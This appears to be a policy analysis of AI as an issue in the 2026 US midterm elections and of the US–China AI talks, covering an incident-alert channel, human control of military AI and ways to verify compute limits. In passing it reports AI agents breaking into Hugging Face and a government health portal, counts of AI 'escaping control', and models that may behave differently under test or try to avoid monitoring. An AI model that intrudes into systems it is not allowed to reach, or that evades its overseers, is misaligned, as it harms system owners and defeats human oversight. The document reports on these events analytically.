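| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| CBS exit poll | Whether corruption and the cost of living were major factors | About 90% for each |
| CNN exit poll | Their top concern, from a list | Economy 39%, democracy 32%, immigration 14% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
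| Gallup, autumn | To rank 11 issues | AI and data centres came 10th |

The NBC breakdown comes from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and the figures on corruption and living costs come from CBS News. Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) gives CNN's early results. Voters who chose health care, foreign policy or crime made up the remaining 15 per cent in that poll, so AI was apparently not an option.

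The results are consistent because a voter can call five issues crucial but name only one as the most important. NBC's figure of 56 per cent shows that AI had become a familiar political concern. The New York Times/Siena figure suggests that few people would choose a candidate over AI alone. If 0.9 per cent of voters had switched parties over AI, the margin would have changed by 1.8 points. That is enough to decide a close race, but Graham would still have lost.

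NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so voters worried about local water supplies and voters worried about human extinction could both have answered "crucial". The networks' figures may not be independent. According to CBS News, one company ran a single voter survey in 2025 for several networks, including CBS, CNN and NBC. In 2026, CBS and CNN both put Trump's approval at 38 per cent.

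Voters had clearer views on AI itself. Two-thirds told NBC that it would do society more harm than good. In September the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults, and 54 per cent of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while only 8 per cent of adults thought it was developing too slowly.

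This unease had not led to broad trust in either party on AI. In the same poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job.

### Four explanations for the result

The simplest explanation is that voters turned against the president's party. About six in ten told CBS that Trump was a factor in their vote for the House, and voters who thought the economy was bad favoured the Democrats. Most voters also disapproved of the effects of his tariffs and of the war with Iran. Young voters moved away from the Republicans, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 people. Young people also worry more about AI, but most told CBS that the cost of living was crucial to their vote.

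The results for candidates backed by the two networks support this explanation. In the closest races, most Republicans lost, whether Leading the Future or Public First funded them. If AI policy had decided those elections, Republicans backed by Public First, which wanted stricter rules, should have done noticeably better.

Anger over data centres probably contributed to the swing. Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict them, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted after attacking him over tax breaks for data centres. During the campaign, an internal Republican memo called the centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" (Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*). Party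 strategists had little reason to invent this weakness in a private memo, though they may have preferred to blame data centres rather than Trump.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party loyalty and ideology. The article suggests that the issue helped the party, but some people may have turned against data centres because a candidate they already liked opposed them. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, most Republicans surveyed said they did not want a data centre nearby, but still voted Republican. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped promoting data centres and promised to halt new permits, but still lost.

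The August survey also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence of demand for safety rules. A local ban may also move construction elsewhere, as CFC production could have moved to countries outside the Montreal Protocol.

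Fear for jobs was more widespread than fear of catastrophe. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65 per cent of respondents saw a high risk that AI's growth would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction. Neither fear has a proven effect on how people voted, and job fears are hard to separate from the economic discontent that hurt Republicans generally.

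Concern about catastrophic risk has the least support as an explanation for the result, but many people shared it. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, a few months after AI agents had done so. About eight in ten adults told AP and NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority, with similar shares in both parties.

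By contrast, slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message had failed where the party most needed it. The racing objection may still be right about national security, but in 2026 it did not give politicians a popular reason to oppose AI rules.

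### What an ambitious politician could infer

Supporters of regulation claimed a large victory. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and expected AI safety to be a test for candidates of both parties in 2028. Bores said allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who leads the House progressives, saw the first signs of an AI "earthquake" in American politics.

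The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, answered that AI was on many voters' minds but decided few votes. It relied on the New York Times/Siena and Gallup results, and noted that AI came last among issues in several NBC exit polls. It conceded that AI may have mattered in some races. More than half of voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and those who did leaned towards the Democrats.

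Cato has better evidence on the size of the effect, but its opponents have a stronger case on its direction, because no prominent race shows a politician losing office for supporting AI safety rules. Even Bores lost to another supporter of regulation. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and the November results give little reason to revise that.

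An ambitious politician could therefore reasonably conclude that supporting AI regulation is safe and occasionally useful, but no substitute for a popular party or a strong economic message. But that support may not produce strict rules on frontier AI. Voters can see data centres and understand job losses, but few will know whether a safety law requires independent tests or only a published plan. A weak law may therefore earn its sponsor almost as much credit as a strong one and provoke less opposition from companies.

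### What the winners promised

The winners' first promises covered more than catastrophic risk. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat backed by Public First, said she would regulate chatbots and seek federal standards for transparency and accountability in generative AI. Casar wanted the new House majority to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology companies a large number of subpoenas. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, had campaigned for a moratorium on data centres in Texas.

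The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and passing a strict law will be difficult even then. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. These obstacles make it easier for a politician to support a strict bill for selfish reasons. A Democrat can vote for it to win credit with worried voters, then blame Trump when it fails, without having to answer for its drawbacks.

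## The US–China talks of 2026

Sixteen days after the midterm elections, President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and on his return he announced "joint guardrails" on AI. By then the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. None of this limits what either country may build, which helps explain how a president who opposes AI regulation could accept it.

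### The September texts

The idea of a US–China dialogue on AI came before the summer's accidents. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed it in May, after Trump's visit to Beijing and two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York, mainly to discuss trade. They also talked about AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* reported that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

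Trump then seemed to rule out anything more. While Xi was in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards at the same summit. The White House published the summit's results on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

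| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | Established | Agreed |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |

The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept the usual term. This difference is harmless because both governments meant AI in general. Both texts' omissions are a more serious problem. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

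Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, lists the alert channel among the steps the two sides still expected to take.

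### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November, hours before he met Xi, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

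The evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted words state a broader aim and do not mention armed forces. In November 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put the agreement in writing.

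Some reports, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), also said the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails". The phrase seems to come from Trump's answers to reporters. In the Czech version in iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, he said that he and Xi thought it good to have safeguards, at least on a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. His later phrases, "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), are no more specific.

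The US and China have held at least one session of the dialogue, in New York in September. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may or may not count as the exchange they had promised for November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that officials had set the next formal session for 27 November. That report is the only source for the date, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced that the session took place.

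There was also no public sign that the channel worked. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### How much a human in the loop would change

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments must still decide which military actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves 600 targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each. He takes part in every decision, but the software may be making most of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

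Something like this may already have happened. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026. The chatbot wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. People were involved at every stage, but only the senior analyst checked the claim. The Pentagon declined to comment.

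The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel, because the New York talks began two days after CNN's story. But the dialogue dates from May, and Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent was already open to discussing "shared risks" before the story appeared. Still, officials could have known about the ship long before CNN did.

The two presidents give up little by keeping humans in charge of starting a war, since neither is likely to want software to make that choice. Their commanders could give up more. Liao said that China's armed forces wanted AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. In September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither country could easily check the other's conduct, because a weapon that needs human approval can look identical to one that does not. The promise is therefore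 less reliable in a fast battle than for decisions that leaders want to keep for themselves.

### Why both governments wanted the talks

Bessent has kept describing AI as a race. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he told CNBC that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

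But a lead does not protect the United States from being blamed for an accident. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government health data portal. If such agents entered a Chinese power network, Beijing might think Washington had ordered an attack, and retaliate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. A warning channel helps them do this even if both countries keep racing and neither trusts the other to show restraint.

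After the New York talks, Bessent said he wanted protocols for runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). China has the same reasons as the United States to fear both.

Chinese experts much prefer this kind of cooperation to a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). The dialogue also lets China appear as America's equal in managing a technology in which both hope to lead.

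The talks did not contradict Trump's attack on "globalist regulation", because they created no international body and gave no foreign official authority over an American company. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead in AI gave him more room to approve discussions. Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

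Trump's tone softened between September and November. In the meantime, the Republicans had lost both chambers of Congress, and polls showed that most Americans wanted AI kept under human control. The election may have influenced him, but his officials had started talking with China before it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described such talks in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting the idea. Part of the change may therefore have been only in what he was willing to say in public.

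### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The company notices, stops the agent and calls a designated office in Washington. Officials there decide that the incident is serious enough to report, and they send Beijing the time of the break-in, the internet addresses the agent used and a way to block it. Their Chinese counterparts isolate the network, confirm that the activity has stopped and report any damage. Each step requires an arrangement that the two governments had not publicly made by early December.

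First, both governments would need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. American state laws allow 72 hours or 15 days for most reports, and may not cover an incident in which nobody is hurt. Companies can also be slow to understand what has happened, and a foreign government might reach its own conclusion in the meantime. OpenAI says it took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to establish that its agents were probably responsible.

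The two countries would then need a threshold for alerting each other. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent that gained unauthorised access to systems in either country. Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warnings but many more of them. The Huxiu commentary cites a British organisation that recorded 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026. Reporting every case would mean about ten alerts a day, and officials might soon stop reading them. If only one case in a hundred passed the threshold, there would be about three alerts a month.

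One solution would be to let technical staff handle minor cases and send only grave ones higher. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The governments would also have to agree on who decides which cases are grave. According to Huxiu, they had not settled this in September, and China did not want the United States to set the definition alone.

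Triolo suggested the staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would need to be on duty at all hours, know whom to call at each company, and be allowed to speak to a rival government without waiting for a minister.

Beijing might not believe even a prompt message, because an attacker would also claim that the intrusion was an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an intrusion was deliberate. If Washington would send the same reassurance either way, Beijing learns nothing from it and its estimate stays at 30 per cent. Now suppose the message includes technical records that Washington could always supply after a real accident, but could fake convincingly only one time in ten after a deliberate intrusion. Beijing's estimate falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4 per cent.

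Those records are also the ones a government least wants to hand over. They could reveal how capable an unreleased model is, how its developer monitors it, or which weakness the model used to break in. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The safest rule would be to share what the other side needs to stop the damage, such as addresses and signs of the agent's activity, and withhold the model and its training details. Verified accounts of the cause could follow.

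The Cold War offers a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. But such a promise helps only if each side takes the other's calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI talks are similarly vulnerable because trade officials run them, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt them.

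### Chips outside the bargain

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, remained the best China could buy with a licence. Bessent said few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips.

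According to Huxiu, Greer had kept chip controls off the agenda in September. A China Daily editorial of 12 November complained that the United States was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. For Washington the two policies are consistent, because the controls protect the American lead and the channel reduces the risk of accidents. They may even have helped each other politically, if Chan is right that Trump approves of talks because he feels the United States is ahead.

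A stronger agreement might have to include chips. In Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race, a laggard is harder to persuade to pause than a leader, and chips are an obvious thing for the United States to offer. Suppose the harm from disaster is 2 on their scale, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1). If the United States is ahead by 0.1, China races whatever happens, so both race, and the United States' expected payoff is 0.32. If the United States sold China enough chips to draw level, both could sustain a pause, raising the United States' expected payoff to 0.50.

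China might take the chips and race anyway, in which case the two countries, racing as equals, would each get a payoff of only 0.125. On these numbers, the United States should make the offer only if it is at least 52 per cent confident that a mutual pause will follow. It could lower the risk by selling the chips in small batches and stopping if China broke the rules. But a government that expects the winner to take everything, as Trump appears to when he says "whoever wins SI wins", will find such an offer very hard to make.

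### Checking a limit on AI development

In a 24 November article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each country could enforce these requirements on its own companies, and the release is public. A limit on training or internal use would do more to prevent loss of control but would be much harder to check.

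| Method | What it could reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Very large data centres | Not what the chips are doing |
| A register of advanced chips | Who owns them and where they are | Smuggled chips, or chips made in secret |
| Inspections of data centres | How many chips there are and how the owner uses them | Inspectors may see commercial or military secrets |
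| Monitoring devices in the chips | Whether a chip took part in a large training run | Owners may tamper with them, and older chips lack them |
| Tests of finished models | Dangerous abilities | The developer may hide its best model, or the model may behave differently in a test |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret projects | Neither is reliable, and governments may not want to reveal their sources |

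The largest AI training projects are visible because of their size. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, then training a model with 10^27 calculations in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts. Satellites would almost certainly detect a site that large. But if the developer spread the work over ten sites, each would use about 40 megawatts and look like an ordinary commercial data centre.

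A chip register would help to find these sites, provided it was nearly complete. If a country had 5 million chips and inspectors could not account for 2 per cent of them, the inspectors would have about 290 days to find the missing 100,000 before those chips could finish the same training run. American sales records would be a poor basis for the register, since China is buying few American chips and making more of its own. Inspectors would probably need access to Chinese chip factories too.

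Monitoring devices could make inspections less intrusive. Each chip would occasionally store a coded fingerprint of its work, and the owner would later have to show that the fingerprints matched the training it had declared. If a country secretly used 29,000 of its million registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 100 of the million at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip used for the run. They might not need to see the model itself if both sides trusted the equipment that compared the fingerprints with the declared training. Building such equipment is a difficult research problem because American and Chinese engineers would each suspect the other side of hiding a back door.

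All these methods work better for training than for what happens afterwards. A developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time to think, which looks much like serving customers. Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10^26 calculations would permit a model as capable as one that had once needed 8 × 10^26. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly, and each change would reopen the negotiation.

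No single method is good enough, but cheating becomes harder when a state must evade several at once. If three independent methods each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a secret project, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5 per cent. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, since a project hidden from the chip register would also escape inspections based on it. Imperfect checks may be enough in a trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma the agreement would also need a penalty for cheating, and it is hard to think of one that Washington and Beijing would both accept.

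### Safety research that rivals can share

Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models raises the question of how much a country can teach its rival about safety without making the rival stronger. During the Cold War, American officials worried that an unauthorised Soviet launch would threaten the United States too, so they told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, which did not make missiles more powerful.

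Some AI safety research is similar. The two countries could share procedures for confining an agent during tests, signs that a model is trying to avoid monitoring, and descriptions of past accidents with sensitive details removed. They could also work together on the devices needed to verify an agreement, since these would be of little use unless both sides understood them.

Other research is harder to share. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product and a better weapon. Detailed tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and a list of ways to break into computers is useful to an attacker. The countries might still compare the general design of these tests and whether a model passed, while keeping their questions secret.

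A self-interested state should share a safety method when the protection it gains is worth more than the advantage it gives up. Suppose a method of confining AI agents would cut the yearly chance of an AI accident in China from 2 to 1 per cent, and such an accident would cost the United States $500 billion. Sharing the method would be worth $5 billion a year to Americans. That would justify losing $1 billion a year in competitive advantage, but not $20 billion.

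Shared research could also make a pause harder to sustain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states that rate the harm from disaster at 5 can sustain a mutual pause when racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster. If shared research cut that risk to 5 per cent, both would race, because they would join a pause only if they rated the harm at 6.8 or higher. Safer racing is a clear improvement if the two would have raced anyway, as they are doing now, but it would be worse than a pause they could otherwise have kept.

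### The limit of the relationship, or a first step

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

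Others think small results can lead to larger ones. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar progress on nuclear weapons, setting up a hotline in 1963 and agreeing to limit some of their missiles in 1972.

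The record so far fits McGuire's view better. Leicht had predicted that Washington would make no real concessions for an international agreement on AI, and in 2026 it made none. It shared no technology, accepted no inspections and tightened its chip controls in the week of the summit. China made no visible concessions either. But the view that the talks are a first step concerns later years, so it is too early to reject it.

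Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the two offices that will run the channel, say what counts as an incident and order a test message. These steps would require almost nothing of either government, so if the two governments cannot manage even these, they are unlikely to agree on inspections.
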